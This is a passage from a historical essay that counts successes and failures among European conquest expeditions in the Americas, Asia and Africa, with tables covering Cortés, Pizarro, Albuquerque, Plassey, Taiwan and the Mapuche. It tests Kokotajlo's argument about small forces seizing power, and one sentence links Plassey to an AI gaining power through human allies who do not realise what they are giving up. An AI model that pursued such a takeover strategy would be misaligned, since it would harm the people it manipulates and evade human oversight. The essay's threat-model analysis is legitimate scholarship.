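| 1523–30 | Alvarado | 400 | Guatemala | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
| 1526 | Ayllón | 600 | Atlantic coast north of Florida | Abandoned within months | No | No |
| 1527–28 | Narváez | 600 | Florida and the Gulf coast | Nearly all of the inland party died | No | No |
| 1527–28 | Montejo | 400 | Eastern Yucatán | Abandoned | No | No |
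| 1531–35 | Montejo | A few hundred | Western and northern Yucatán | Abandoned | No | No |
| 1531–33 | Pizarro | 168 | Inca empire | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
| 1535–37 | Almagro | 500 | Chile | Turned back | No | No |
| 1535–41 | Mendoza | 1,500 | Río de la Plata | Buenos Aires abandoned, Asunción survived | No | Yes |
| 1536–39 | Quesada | 800 | Highlands of Colombia | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
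| 1539–43 | De Soto | 600 | Florida and the interior | Leader died, survivors left | No | No |
| 1540–42 | Coronado | 350 | New Mexico and the plains | Turned back | No | No |
| 1540–53 | Valdivia | 150 | Chile | Held the centre but not the south | No | Yes |
| 1540–47 | Montejo the Younger | 350 | Northern Yucatán | Lasting control | Yes | Yes |
| 1559–61 | Luna | 1,500 | Gulf coast of Florida | Abandoned after a hurricane | No | No |
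| 1565–74 | Menéndez | 800 | Florida | Held St Augustine but little else | No | Yes |
| 1569–72 | Quesada | 500 or more | Interior of Colombia | Nearly 500 Spaniards died | No | No |

Of the 23 attempts, 7 (30 percent) succeeded by the strict definition and 10 (43 percent) by the generous one. That is 2.3 and 1.3 failures per success, respectively. Hernández de Córdoba went to explore and take slaves, and may not have meant to conquer anything. Excluding his expedition lowers the ratios to 2.1 and 1.2. Kokotajlo's guess was about right by the generous definition and slightly too optimistic by the strict one.

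Three expeditions account for the difference between the two counts. Mendoza's colonists starved at Buenos Aires, but some of them went upriver and founded Asunción, which lasted. Valdivia founded Santiago and held central Chile, then died fighting in the south. Menéndez founded St Augustine, which is still there, yet *Indios y conquistadores españoles en América del Norte* heads a section on this period *La imposible sumisión de Florida* (the impossible subjection of Florida). A very generous reader might also credit Ojeda and Nicuesa with Santa María in Darién, which survivors of their expeditions founded. Spaniards later abandoned the town, but only after using it as a base for the conquest of Panama. That would make 12 successes and 11 failures.

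An expedition counted as a success could still go badly for the Spaniards on it. Quesada recruited about 800 Spaniards, of whom 197, including himself, reached the Colombian highlands. Restall and Fernández-Armesto attribute the deaths of the rest to hunger and disease. A Spaniard was therefore roughly twice as likely to survive de Soto's failed expedition as Quesada's march to the highlands. In the two years after the march, Quesada's survivors gathered a fortune in gold and emeralds from the Muisca, the people of the highlands, founded three towns, and lost no men in combat. But Quesada had been licensed only to explore, not to conquer, and the Crown gave the governorship he wanted to someone else.

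The median strict success started with about 350 Spaniards and the median failure with about 500, so size doesn't suggest that the failures were underfunded or badly led, as a defender of the conquest argument might suspect, and therefore not comparable to Cortés's expedition. However, the table counts only the Spaniards who started each expedition, not their allies. Restall and Fernández-Armesto write that in most conquests indigenous auxiliaries outnumbered the Spaniards and went into battle ahead of them. The conquerors hardly mentioned these allies because they wrote their reports to win rewards from the king and wanted the credit for themselves.

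Ponce de León, Narváez, Almagro, de Soto and Quesada had all taken part in successful conquests before they led expeditions that failed. A leader's earlier record is a fairer measure of his ability than his later reputation, because it doesn't depend on how his next expedition ended. Earlier success therefore did not guarantee later success, though these five cases can't show whether it improved the odds.

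The table is a hand-picked sample. It includes the failures that historians most often describe and some routine successes, such as Cuba, because listing only failures would repeat the essayists' mistake in the other direction. Someone else could add Spanish victories in Jamaica, Quito and western Mexico, or disasters in Patagonia and on the Amazon. The attempts are also not independent. Six of the 16 strict failures took place in or near Florida, and without that region the strict count becomes 7 successes in 17 attempts. Even if all 23 attempts were independent and drawn at random, 7 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 16 to 51 percent.

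Still, the count weakens one version of each side's case. Most leaders with similar equipment failed, so it is hard to argue that Cortés was typical, but Alvarado, Quesada and the younger Montejo succeeded too, so it is also hard to argue that he was a one-in-a-thousand exception. Most of the successes were much smaller than his, however. Only two rows of the table describe a victory over a state of several million people, and subduing the villages of Puerto Rico is weak evidence about anyone's chances against such a state.

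Territories also fell at a higher rate than expeditions succeeded, because a territory that drove off one expedition often had to face another. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, a territory that faced up to three attempts would have about a 66 percent chance of falling (1 − 0.7³). Yucatán fell on the third serious attempt, but Spain and its colonies could keep supplying new expeditions with men, ships and loans. The rate per attempt is the relevant one for a single small band, such as Narváez's in Florida, which had no second chance.

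### The royal licences

A better list would include expeditions whether or not anyone remembered them. The licences come close to this, because royal officials drew them up before an expedition sailed, when nobody knew how it would end. Diego Fernández Sotelo describes how each licence led to contracts with financiers, shipowners, suppliers and recruits, many of them signed before a notary. Even a leader who vanished at sea might therefore have left records in Seville.

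José Luis Cortés counts 75 licences for expeditions in the sixteenth century. *Las Ordenanzas de 1573, sus antecedentes y consecuencias* (Del Vas Mingo, 1985) gives dates and archive references for 42 of them, from 1503 to 1596. Del Vas Mingo published the texts of 75 the following year. The 1985 article is about the law, so it does not record how the expeditions ended. José Luis Cortés says only that not all the contracts achieved their aims.

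His article does, however, contain a usable sample. It is about slavery and lists the 31 licences that allowed the holder to bring enslaved Africans, so he had no reason to favour expeditions that succeeded. This permission was almost standard from Pizarro's licence of 1529 onwards. Thirteen of the listed licences date from 1529 to 1540, when conquest on the mainland was at its height, and the fate of most of their holders is well known.

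Four of the thirteen led to lasting control. They belonged to Pizarro, to Pedro de Heredia, who founded Cartagena, to Pedro Fernández de Lugo, the governor who sent Quesada inland, and to Sebastián de Benalcázar, who governed Popayán in southern Colombia. Five failed. Mendoza, Almagro and de Soto are in the table above. Felipe Gutiérrez lost most of his settlers to hunger and disease in Veragua, and Diego Gutiérrez died fighting in Costa Rica. Pedro de Alvarado, the conqueror of Guatemala, died in 1541 before he could begin the Pacific voyage he was licensed to make. The remaining three, Joan Pacheco, Juan Despes and Gabriel de Socarras, founded nothing that the standard histories record and may never have sailed.

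That makes 1.25 failures for every success among the expeditions known to have been tried, or 2.25 if every licence without a lasting result counts as a failure. These figures are very close to those from the hand-picked table, and again Kokotajlo's range lies mostly between them. Five of the thirteen licences correspond to expeditions in the table, which makes the agreement weaker evidence, but it still suggests that choosing famous cases did not badly distort the table.

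The sample also has defects. Benalcázar had already taken Popayán when he received his licence in 1540, so the Crown was partly recognising a success. Without him, the ratios rise to 1.7 and 3. Including later licences would probably raise them further. Francisco de Orellana, licensed in 1544, died on the Amazon. Diego Fernández de Serpa and Pedro Maraver de Silva, licensed in 1568, were both killed by the peoples they had come to subdue in what is now Venezuela and the Guianas.

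Matching licences to expeditions also takes care. The conquest of Mexico appears in del Vas Mingo's list under Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who received a licence in November 1518. Cortés sailed as his deputy and then defied him. Coronado and Luna are missing from the list because the viceroys of New Spain sent them. Some licences covered only exploration or trade. From 1573 the Crown replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification", so a search for "conquest" would miss the later expeditions.

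Another problem is that some targets were harder than others, but a researcher could use the terms of the licences to estimate how hard a target seemed in advance. Del Vas Mingo found that the Crown offered more generous tax exemptions when an enterprise looked difficult. From 1544 it gave unusually wide powers to the men who went to New Andalusia and the Río de la Plata, remote regions whose inhabitants were reputed to be warlike. The Crown also planned for failure. José Luis Cortés reports that Pacheco would have owed 10 ducats for each enslaved person he had brought if his expedition failed, when the ordinary licence fee was 2.

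Kokotajlo said his argument would hold unless his guess was wrong by orders of magnitude. An error that large is close to impossible for licensed expeditions. At least six of the 75 licences led to lasting control, namely the four above, Montejo's of 1526 and the one held by Velázquez. Even if all the others failed, there would be fewer than 12 failures for every success. Local governors also sent out many smaller raids without a royal licence. Nobody knows how many of those failed, but few of them would meet Kokotajlo's condition of a similar initial investment.

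### Two out of two

Kokotajlo's other claim depends on what counts as an attempt. Pizarro had sailed south from Panama twice before the voyage that ended in the conquest. In 1524, he took about 80 men and turned back after hunger and fighting with the inhabitants of the Colombian coast. He left again in 1526 with about 160. Most of them gave up, but he and a few companions went on to the Inca port of Tumbes, where the inhabitants received them peacefully. When he obtained his licence in 1529, he and Almagro had already explored part of the coast it covered, according to Wikiwand's *Capitulation of Toledo of 1529*.

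The course website Sophia describes Pizarro's first two voyages as failed efforts against the Incas. Calling them scouting trips is at least as reasonable, since he did not attack the Inca state on either one. But if they don't count as failed conquests, then by the same rule Hernández de Córdoba's trip to Yucatán shouldn't either.

The conquest of Mexico can be counted as one attempt or two. On the night of 30 June 1520, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán and killed several hundred Spaniards and a larger number of their allies. He returned the next year with Spanish reinforcements who had landed since, and with thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, an independent state hostile to the Aztecs. Counting by campaign gives a defeat in 1520 and a victory in 1521. Counting the whole war as one attempt is also defensible, because Cortés never left the region or lost his main ally, whereas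 Montejo left Yucatán altogether.

On the harshest count, the Spaniards made five attempts on the great empires, three against the Incas and two against the Aztecs, and succeeded in two. Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, and estimates the chance of another success as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. Two successes in two attempts give an estimate of 75 percent, and two in five give 43 percent. With so few cases, the choice of what counts as an attempt changes the estimate by more than 30 percentage points.

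A perfect record also doesn't show how close the Spaniards came to losing. Kokotajlo made this point himself in the same exchange, when he had read only the early parts of Prescott's history. He wrote that the peoples Cortés met on his way to Tenochtitlán could have wiped out his whole force with a few days of sustained attacks, and that skilful and lucky diplomacy had saved him.

That Cortés and Pizarro both succeeded is some evidence that the empires were not harder targets than the rest. Of the other 21 attempts in the table, 5 were strict successes, or 24 percent, and two attempts with that chance would both succeed only about 6 percent of the time. So either Cortés and Pizarro were lucky, or something about them or their targets gave them better odds than most. Choosing empires by size also selects for whatever large empires have in common. One candidate is centralisation. *Conquests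 and Colonization* says both states were so centralised that power passed to the Spaniards fairly quickly once the leadership had collapsed.

The Americas had no third empire the size of the Aztec or Inca to add to the list. The Tarascan kingdom in western Mexico was large by American standards, and its ruler submitted to Cortés's lieutenants in 1522 with little fighting. But the Tarascans had just seen Tenochtitlán fall, so their surrender was partly a result of Cortés's victory and doesn't count as an independent third success.

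## Portuguese, Dutch and English campaigns in Asia and Africa

The third precedent in the conquest argument comes from Asia because the Americas had no third great empire. Kokotajlo gave the wrong date when he wrote that Afonso de Albuquerque had completed his plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513. In March of that year, Albuquerque attacked Aden, one of the ports the plan most depended on, and its defenders drove him off.

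The Portuguese planned to control the narrow passages through which trade entered and left the Indian Ocean. Ships sailing to and from China passed Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, and ships using the Persian Gulf passed Hormuz. Aden lay near the mouth of the Red Sea, the route by which Asian spices reached Egypt and then Venice. Of these three ports, Albuquerque held only Malacca at the end of 1513. He also held Goa, on the west coast of India, which was not in the original plan but became the Portuguese capital in Asia. He secured Hormuz in 1515, a few months before he died, but the Portuguese never gained lasting control of Aden.

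### Albuquerque's seven attacks

The table lists Albuquerque's attacks on major ports. The numbers are approximate, and most of them come from the Portuguese side.

| Date | Target | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1507 | Hormuz | 460 men, 6 ships | King submitted, but the Portuguese left within months |
| January 1510 | Calicut | Nearly 2,000 men | Driven out |
| Early 1510 | Goa | 1,600 Portuguese and local allies, 23 ships | Taken, then lost in May |
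| November 1510 | Goa | 1,680 Portuguese and local allies, 34 ships | Lasting control |
| 1511 | Malacca | About 1,200 men | Lasting control |
| March 1513 | Aden | 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indians, 20 ships | Driven off |
| 1515 | Hormuz | 1,500 Portuguese and 700 Indians | Lasting control |

Three of the seven attacks (43 percent) led to lasting control. Counting by port gives three out of five. Albuquerque also sacked several small towns on the coast of Oman in 1507, and adding those would raise the rate. But he was the most successful Portuguese commander in Asia, which is why Kokotajlo's search found him, so his record probably overstates how well the average captain did.

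The attack on Calicut began well, but Fernando Coutinho, the marshal of Portugal, insisted on pushing through the city to loot the ruler's palace. The defenders ambushed his men in the narrow lanes on the way back and killed him. Albuquerque, seriously wounded, barely reached the ships. At Aden, the scaling ladders broke under the weight of the men crowding onto them, which cut off those already over the wall. Roger Lee de Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, takes the failure at Aden as a sign that the Portuguese were much weaker when they couldn't rely on their ships, and also blames a breakdown in command.

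Albuquerque succeeded at Goa and Hormuz only on the second try. When the sultanate of Bijapur retook Goa in May 1510, Albuquerque's men escaped to their ships, waited out the monsoon in the river with little food, and returned in November with reinforcements. Ships gave him a refuge after a defeat as well as an advantage in battle, and the fleets that the Portuguese Crown sent to India nearly every year gave him the means to try again.

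The odds Albuquerque faced are harder to establish than his results. Kokotajlo says that his enemies usually outnumbered him by a wide margin, which is probably true, but Portuguese chroniclers exaggerated such margins. Some chroniclers wrote that about 100 Portuguese held off 80,000 men from Calicut in the defence of Cochin in 1504, before Albuquerque became governor. De Jesus estimates that about 130 Portuguese, helped by Cochin's own small army, faced at most 5,000. That reduces the odds from 800 to one to less than 40 to one, even without counting Cochin's soldiers. Anyone who accepts the chroniclers' figures will think that a very small advantage in weapons can overcome enormous numbers.

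Even with these corrections, Albuquerque's record is remarkable. With no more than a few thousand men at a time, he took three of the richest ports in Asia in five years, thousands of miles from home. But the Portuguese took the ports to shut everyone else out of the trade, and they largely failed. From the 1530s, according to de Jesus, the sultanate of Aceh in Sumatra revived its pepper trade with the help of Ottoman weapons. By the 1560s, about as much pepper was reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea as before the Portuguese arrived.

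### Beyond the reach of the ships

Kokotajlo thought European ships were an important but incomplete explanation for Albuquerque's success, because Albuquerque's men also fought many battles on land. Most of those battles were assaults on ports or attempts to hold them. But one battle near Goa in 1512 supports Kokotajlo. Albuquerque's naval guns could not break the fort of Benastarim, so he fought in the fields around it. De Jesus describes how trained formations of pikemen and arquebusiers (soldiers with early muskets) forced the enemy to retreat and surrender the fort.

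That advantage on land did not last. In 1546 the sultanate of Gujarat besieged the Portuguese fort at Diu, and the Portuguese captain reported that "they besieged me like the French." A relief fleet saved him. The following year the governor, João de Castro, landed near Broach with about 1,800 men to confront the sultan, who had about 5,000 men with field guns and war elephants. The Gujaratis pretended to retreat to draw the Portuguese away from their boats. Castro saw the trap and pulled back, and the sultan declined to fight near the river. De Jesus concludes that by this time the Portuguese had lost the technological edge of the century's first decades. Guns had spread quickly, and in 1546 an official counted more than 130 smuggled cannons bearing the Portuguese royal arms in the kingdoms around Cochin.

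The Portuguese did much worse when they tried to conquer inland territory. In 1569 Francisco Barreto, a former governor of Portuguese India, left Lisbon with about 1,000 men to seize the gold mines of Mutapa, a state in and around present-day Zimbabwe. He went up the Zambezi, where fever killed many of his men and disease killed their horses. The Portuguese suspected local Muslim traders of poisoning them and massacred the traders. According to a reference article from EBSCO, 600 Portuguese defeated 10,000 Africans in the only major battle of the 1572 campaign. The victory gained them almost nothing. Barreto died in 1573, and his successor reached some of the goldfields but found that extracting the gold took far more labour than he could supply. Like de Soto in North America, the Portuguese won a battle against heavy odds but failed to control the country.

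Kandy, a kingdom in the mountains of Sri Lanka, defeated the Portuguese repeatedly. The Portuguese already dominated much of the coast, and in 1594 they marched inland with several hundred of their own soldiers and thousands of Sinhalese troops. They brought a Kandyan princess they had raised as a Catholic and planned to rule through her, much as Pizarro ruled through Manco Inca. But they killed their main local ally because they suspected him of treason, and most of the Sinhalese troops deserted. The Kandyans destroyed the rest of the army.

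Another invasion, in 1603, ended in retreat. In 1630 the Kandyans killed the Portuguese governor and destroyed his army after many of his Sinhalese soldiers changed sides. They destroyed another Portuguese army in 1638. Local allies had made Cortés's army large enough to take Tenochtitlán, but an army that depends on allies can fall apart when they leave, as happened to the Portuguese more than once. Kandy kept its independence until 1815, when the British took it with the help of Kandyan nobles.

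The most famous Portuguese defeat is the least relevant to how small forces fare. In 1578 King Sebastian invaded Morocco with some 20,000 men to restore a deposed sultan. A larger Moroccan army, also well supplied with guns, defeated him at Alcácer Quibir, killing him and killing or capturing nearly all his men. Sebastian commanded a national army a short voyage from home, so his defeat should count neither for nor against the chances of a few hundred adventurers.

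### Defeats by China and the Mughals

The idea that the Portuguese were nearly unbeatable at sea is compatible with their inland defeats but harder to reconcile with their first clashes with China. Portuguese merchants had been trading near Canton for several years when the Ming emperor died in 1521 and officials ordered foreigners to leave. The merchants refused, and a Chinese fleet of about 50 vessels blockaded them for weeks, until the survivors broke out with three ships.

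Martim Afonso de Melo arrived the next year with a handful of ships and about 300 men, hoping to make peace and build a fort. A Ming fleet attacked him and took two of his ships, and Chinese officials later executed the prisoners. De Jesus calls this a resounding defeat and reports that the Chinese had already copied captured Portuguese guns and used the copies in the battle. In the 1550s, after the Portuguese had stopped fighting, Chinese officials let them settle at Macau, where they paid rent.

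The English East India Company, a trading company with a royal charter, made a similar mistake in 1686, when it sent about ten ships and 600 soldiers against the Mughal empire, which had well over 100 million people. Josiah Child, the head of the Company in London, sent them to win a fortified base in Bengal and better terms of trade. Their orders included capturing the port of Chittagong, but fighting broke out at Hugli before the whole force had arrived. The English withdrew to a swampy island, where fever killed many of them, and when they reached Chittagong their commander decided not to attack.

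On the other side of India, the Company's men seized Mughal merchant ships. In response, a Mughal admiral landed on Bombay in 1689, occupied most of the island and besieged the English in their fort for more than a year. The Company sent envoys to beg the emperor Aurangzeb for forgiveness. He fined the Company 150,000 rupees and let it resume trading in 1690. That year its agent Job Charnock set up the post in Bengal that became Calcutta.

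The English survived this defeat because Aurangzeb found their trade useful and did not consider them dangerous enough to expel. His decision seemed sensible in 1690, but much less so after the Company took control of Bengal two generations later.

### How the Dutch lost Taiwan

The best-documented contest between European and Chinese forces in this period took place on Taiwan. Tonio Andrade's *Lost Colony* (2011) reconstructs it from Dutch and Chinese sources. The Dutch East India Company settled on the island in 1624, after Ming forces forced it to give up a fort on the nearby Penghu islands. In the 1630s it subdued many of Taiwan's villages with a few hundred soldiers. It then encouraged Chinese farmers to immigrate, and taxed them.

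The attacker was Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga. He had inherited a trading and pirate empire from his father, whose fleet had defeated the Dutch off the Chinese coast in 1633. Zheng fought for the fallen Ming dynasty against the Manchu Qing dynasty. After his attack on Nanjing failed disastrously in 1659, he needed a safer base. He Bin, a Chinese interpreter who had worked for the Dutch, defected to him and urged him to take Taiwan. The Dutch governor, Frederick Coyett, expected an invasion, but the commander of a fleet sent to protect the colony did not believe him and left early in 1661 with most of the ships.

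Zheng landed on 30 April 1661 with the first part of an army of about 25,000. Coyett had roughly 1,200 soldiers. The invasion fleet used a high tide to pass through a shallow channel, out of range of the guns at Zeelandia, the main Dutch fort. A Dutch captain, Thomas Pedel, marched out with 240 musketeers, confident that Chinese soldiers would run when they heard gunfire. Zheng's soldiers kept advancing in good order while another detachment came up behind the Dutch, and Pedel and about half his men died. At sea, the largest Dutch warship blew up while fighting many junks. A smaller fort on the mainland surrendered within days.

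Zeelandia was a much harder target because its projecting bastions, a European design, let the defenders fire along the walls at attackers. When Zheng tried to storm the fort in May, crossfire from the bastions killed so many of his men that he besieged it instead. His army soon ran short of food. Zheng had expected the seasonal wind to stop any message from reaching Batavia, the Company's headquarters in Java, but a Dutch ship escaped and sailed there against the wind. A relief fleet with about 700 soldiers arrived in August, but storms drove it away for weeks and its attack in September failed.

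In December a sergeant in the Dutch garrison, Hans Jurgen Radis, deserted and advised Zheng to capture a small outwork on a hill overlooking the fort. Zheng's gunners destroyed it in one day in January 1662. Once Zheng had taken the hill, Zeelandia could not hold out, and Coyett surrendered on 1 February after a nine-month siege.

Andrade found that the Dutch had no advantage in muskets or cannons, and that Zheng's soldiers were at least as well drilled. But the Dutch had better fortresses and ships that sailed better into the wind, and both nearly saved the colony. Andrade attributes Zheng's victory largely to better leadership and thinks the Dutch could have won.

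When Zheng Chenggong took Taiwan, the Dutch lost a colony they already held, so the case doesn't belong in the same count as the failed attempt to conquer Kandy. In a list of attempts it would appear as a success for Zheng, who governed no recognised state but commanded far too many men to count as a small force. The case is mainly useful for showing how much the Dutch could do with their advantages. These were enough for a few hundred soldiers to subdue scattered villages in the 1630s, and later for a garrison of about 1,200 to hold a fort for nine months against an army some twenty times as large, but not for the Dutch to defeat a large, well-led army in the open.

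### Did Europeans hold their ports on sufferance?

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that such defeats were typical and that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asian and African states before about 1750. According to the Asian Review of Books' summary of the book, Europeans outside the Americas held at best some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it.

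Sharman disputes the theory of the "military revolution", which holds that constant wars in Europe produced weapons, tactics and states that the rest of the world could not match. His article *Myths of military revolution* argues that the features that defined this revolution in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. It attributes European expansion to local allies and especially to the Europeans' deference to powerful states. He also thinks Europeans dominated the sea by default. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, he holds that Asian and African rulers cared mainly about land and were largely indifferent to what happened on the water.

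Much of this history resembles the cases above. The Portuguese held Macau with Chinese permission, and the English returned to Bengal with Aurangzeb's permission. A Portuguese governor attacked Diu with a huge fleet in 1531 and failed. The Portuguese got their fort there four years later because the sultan of Gujarat wanted their help against the Mughals.

Other cases fit this account less well. Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz by force or the threat of it. Bijapur spent most of 1571 trying to retake Goa with an army many times the size of the garrison before giving up, so the sultan clearly wasn't tolerating the Portuguese out of indifference. In 1621 the Dutch conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, with fewer than 2,000 soldiers, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. Albuquerque's pikemen at Benastarim are also an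 exception to the claim about tactics, though De Jesus notes that the Portuguese abandoned the system when Albuquerque died and revived it only in the 1540s.

De Jesus agrees that few Asian states had a navy, so the Portuguese often fought merchants defending their own trade. But he thinks religion and a preference for land are too simple an explanation, because many sultans welcomed merchants and looked after them. Rulers could also have practical reasons to tolerate the Portuguese. In the 1540s Bijapur could not easily expel the Portuguese, who were unable to conquer it. Bijapur also needed the horses and sulphur they shipped from the Persian Gulf, and Castro used this to negotiate peace.

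If Sharman is even roughly right, Albuquerque is a weaker precedent than Cortés or Pizarro. He took Goa from Bijapur, a large state that survived the loss, while Malacca and Hormuz were the capitals of trading kingdoms far smaller than the Aztec or Inca empire. His conquests are good evidence that a small force with a strong advantage in one domain can seize what that advantage lets it reach, but they add little support for Kokotajlo's broader conclusion, which is about overrunning large regions.

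### Plassey

Sharman's thesis only covers the period up to about 1750, and the best reply to it begins with Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757. A reader suggested Plassey to Kokotajlo as a further precedent, but was wrong about the trading post. The East India Company had been trading in Bengal for about a century, and it sent Clive there to recover Calcutta, which Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, had captured in 1756.

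Clive retook the city and then joined a plot to replace the nawab. The plotters included rich bankers and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, of whom fewer than 1,000 were Europeans. The nawab had perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar and other commanders kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. Fewer than 30 of the Company's men died. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab and collected enormous payments from him.

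In 1764 a Company army of about 7,000 defeated a much larger coalition at Buxar, and the next year the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, a province with 20 million people or more. By the 1790s the Company had a larger income than any Indian state, which it used to pay for further conquests.

Plassey is a better case for the conquest argument than Albuquerque's campaigns. The East India Company gained control over the government of a large, rich territory with a few thousand men, a conspiracy and a good deal of bribery. Epidemics like those that helped Europeans conquer the Americas played no part. Plassey also fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that an AI might gain power through human allies who do not realise how much they are giving up, because Mir Jafar thought he was using the Company to win a throne.

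The circumstances were very favourable, however. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his successors lost control of most of the empire, and an Iranian army sacked Delhi in 1739. The nawab of Bengal was effectively independent and could not expect an imperial army to rescue him. When the Company chose a ruler in 1757, it was operating in the same province where it had begged for pardon in 1690, but against a very different opponent. It also now had a larger army of trained Indian soldiers and the support of a Royal Navy squadron.

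Plassey is another case that people chose because the small force won. In 1741 the Indian kingdom of Travancore defeated a Dutch force at Colachel and took many prisoners, one of whom went on to train its army. In 1759 the Dutch sent about 1,500 troops to Bengal to challenge the English, who destroyed them in a short battle. In 1779 an English East India Company army from Bombay marched inland against the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, and had to surrender its gains. Any estimate of how often a European company could expect a victory like Plassey should include these defeats.

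### Failed attempts or limited aims

A defender of the conquest argument can object that most Europeans in Asia wanted to trade, so it makes little sense to criticise them for failing to conquer China. This objection holds in some cases but not others, depending on what the Europeans were trying to do.

| Campaign | Aim | European troops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in China, 1521–22 | Trade, and later a fort | A few hundred | Driven out |
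| Portuguese on the Zambezi, 1569–75 | Seize inland goldfields | About 1,000 | Abandoned |
| Portuguese in Morocco, 1578 | Restore a friendly sultan | Some 20,000 | Army destroyed |
| Portuguese in Kandy, 1594–1638 | Conquer the kingdom | Hundreds in each invasion | Four failures |
| Dutch in Banda, 1621 | Control the nutmeg supply | Fewer than 2,000 | Conquered |
| Dutch in Taiwan, 1661–62 | Keep a colony | About 1,200, then 700 more | Colony lost |
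| English against the Mughals, 1686–90 | A fortified base and better trade | Several hundred | Sued for peace |
| English in Bengal, 1757 | Replace the ruler | Fewer than 1,000 | Succeeded |

In Kandy and on the Zambezi, the Portuguese tried to conquer inland territory with small forces, guns and experienced officers, and lost. Kokotajlo is right that there were no other Indian Oceans for the Portuguese to fail at conquering, but they did fail to conquer Kandy and Mutapa. The attacks on Calicut and Aden also failed, though their aims were more limited, since Albuquerque wanted only the ports.

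The Portuguese in China and the English in the 1680s also had limited aims, and failed to achieve even those. We can't use either defeat to estimate the chance that a small force would overthrow an empire, because neither force tried to. But both are evidence that it would not have been easy. If several hundred soldiers and ten ships could not win a fortified trading post from the Mughals in 1686, they would have been very unlikely to overthrow the emperor, Aurangzeb.

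The table can't show how often these campaigns succeeded, because most of its rows are defeats that critics of European superiority like to cite. Someone looking for successes could add Spain's conquest of Manila with a few hundred men in 1571, or Dutch victories in Java.

Europeans often limited their aims because the target was strong. In 1576 the Spanish governor in Manila, Francisco de Sande, asked Philip II for 4,000 to 6,000 men to conquer China, about ten times as many as Cortés had landed with in Mexico. Ten years later the colony's leaders thought they would need 10,000 to 12,000 men from Spain, along with thousands of Japanese and Filipino allies. Philip approved neither plan, so a list of failed attempts at conquest would not include an invasion of China.

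## Stalemates, slow conquests and reversals

Outcome coding is the rule by which a researcher records an attempt as a success, a failure or something else, and at what date. The result can depend on the date chosen. The count of 23 Spanish attempts used a limit of about ten years for a strict success. That limit works well for Puerto Rico but badly for a war that lasted forty years, or for a colony that lost its territory after eighty years and regained most of it sixteen years later.

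### The Mapuche

Valdivia's opponents in southern Chile were the Mapuche, a farming people with no king or capital to capture. *Huincas y Mapuches (1550-1662)* (Zapater 1997) begins in 1550, when Valdivia crossed the Biobío river for the second time and entered their country. Three years later they killed him. Americas Quarterly's *When Chile's Indigenous Made the Spanish Back Down* recounts that they also forced the Spaniards out of all but one of their settlements in Mapuche territory, and that a war chief named Lautaro marched on Santiago. The Spaniards recovered only when reinforcements arrived from Peru. They captured and executed another war chief, Caupolicán, in 1558. According to the Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino, they were re-establishing their forts and cities while the war continued.

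The Spanish kept a string of towns in southern Chile for forty years. In December 1598 a Mapuche force of about 300 ambushed the governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, at Curalaba and killed him and nearly all his companions. By 1604 the Mapuche had destroyed or emptied all seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío. A chronicler of the time put the Spanish dead at more than 3,000.

Raids and campaigns continued until January 1641, when another governor, the Marquis of Baides, met Mapuche leaders at Quilín, deep in their territory. He attended a llama sacrifice and drank maize beer with the chiefs. According to Americas Quarterly, the resulting agreement formally recognized the Mapuche as an independent people, with the Biobío as the empire's southern frontier, and Philip IV ratified it in 1643.

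Machuca-Sierra and Gloël (2025), in *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, instead regard the talk of Mapuche sovereignty as a modern idea projected onto the seventeenth century. They compared the records of the main peace meetings between 1593 and 1647. Mapuche leaders promised obedience to the king at every meeting, and no document explicitly recognised their sovereignty. At Quilín the leaders accepted that the Spaniards would rebuild the lost towns, and agreed to fight for the Spaniards when asked. Machuca-Sierra and Gloël grant that the Mapuche became vassals voluntarily, on better terms than conquered peoples got, because they had resisted so stubbornly.

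Someone who classifies outcomes by the wording of agreements would therefore record a Spanish success in 1641. They would also record one in 1593, when several Mapuche groups made much the same promise to Óñez de Loyola, five years before Curalaba. Spanish officials also wrote the records of these agreements, so the records mainly show how the Spaniards understood them. Control of territory is a better test of conquest, and by that test Spain had failed.

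Chile became independent in 1818, and its constitutions claimed the south. Crow, in *Troubled negotiations*, finds that the Mapuche still controlled the land below the Biobío for the first decades after independence. Chile's new leaders believed that a legitimate state must govern all its territory in the same way. Schulz (2019), in *Territorial sovereignty and the end of inter-cultural diplomacy along the "Southern frontier"*, thinks this is why they abandoned Spain's long practice of making treaties with the Mapuche. The Chilean army occupied the region between 1861 and 1883. When the last big rising came in November 1881, the army beat back most of the attacks within days.

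### The Chichimeca, the Itza and the Pueblos

"Chichimeca" was a loose name for the mostly nomadic peoples of the dry country north of Mexico City. After Spaniards found silver at Zacatecas in 1546, Chichimeca bands began attacking the wagons and ranches along the roads to the mines. The viceroys built forts and hired soldiers, but many soldiers made their money by selling captives as slaves, which provoked more raids.

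In the late 1580s a new viceroy, the Marquis of Villamanrique, decided that the soldiers were prolonging the war. He cut their numbers, banned the slave-taking and offered food, clothing and tools to bands that would settle down. These measures ended most of the fighting by about 1590, after forty years in which the Spaniards had failed to win peace by force. In 1591 Villamanrique's successor sent some 400 families from Tlaxcala, Cortés's old ally, to farm alongside the former raiders.

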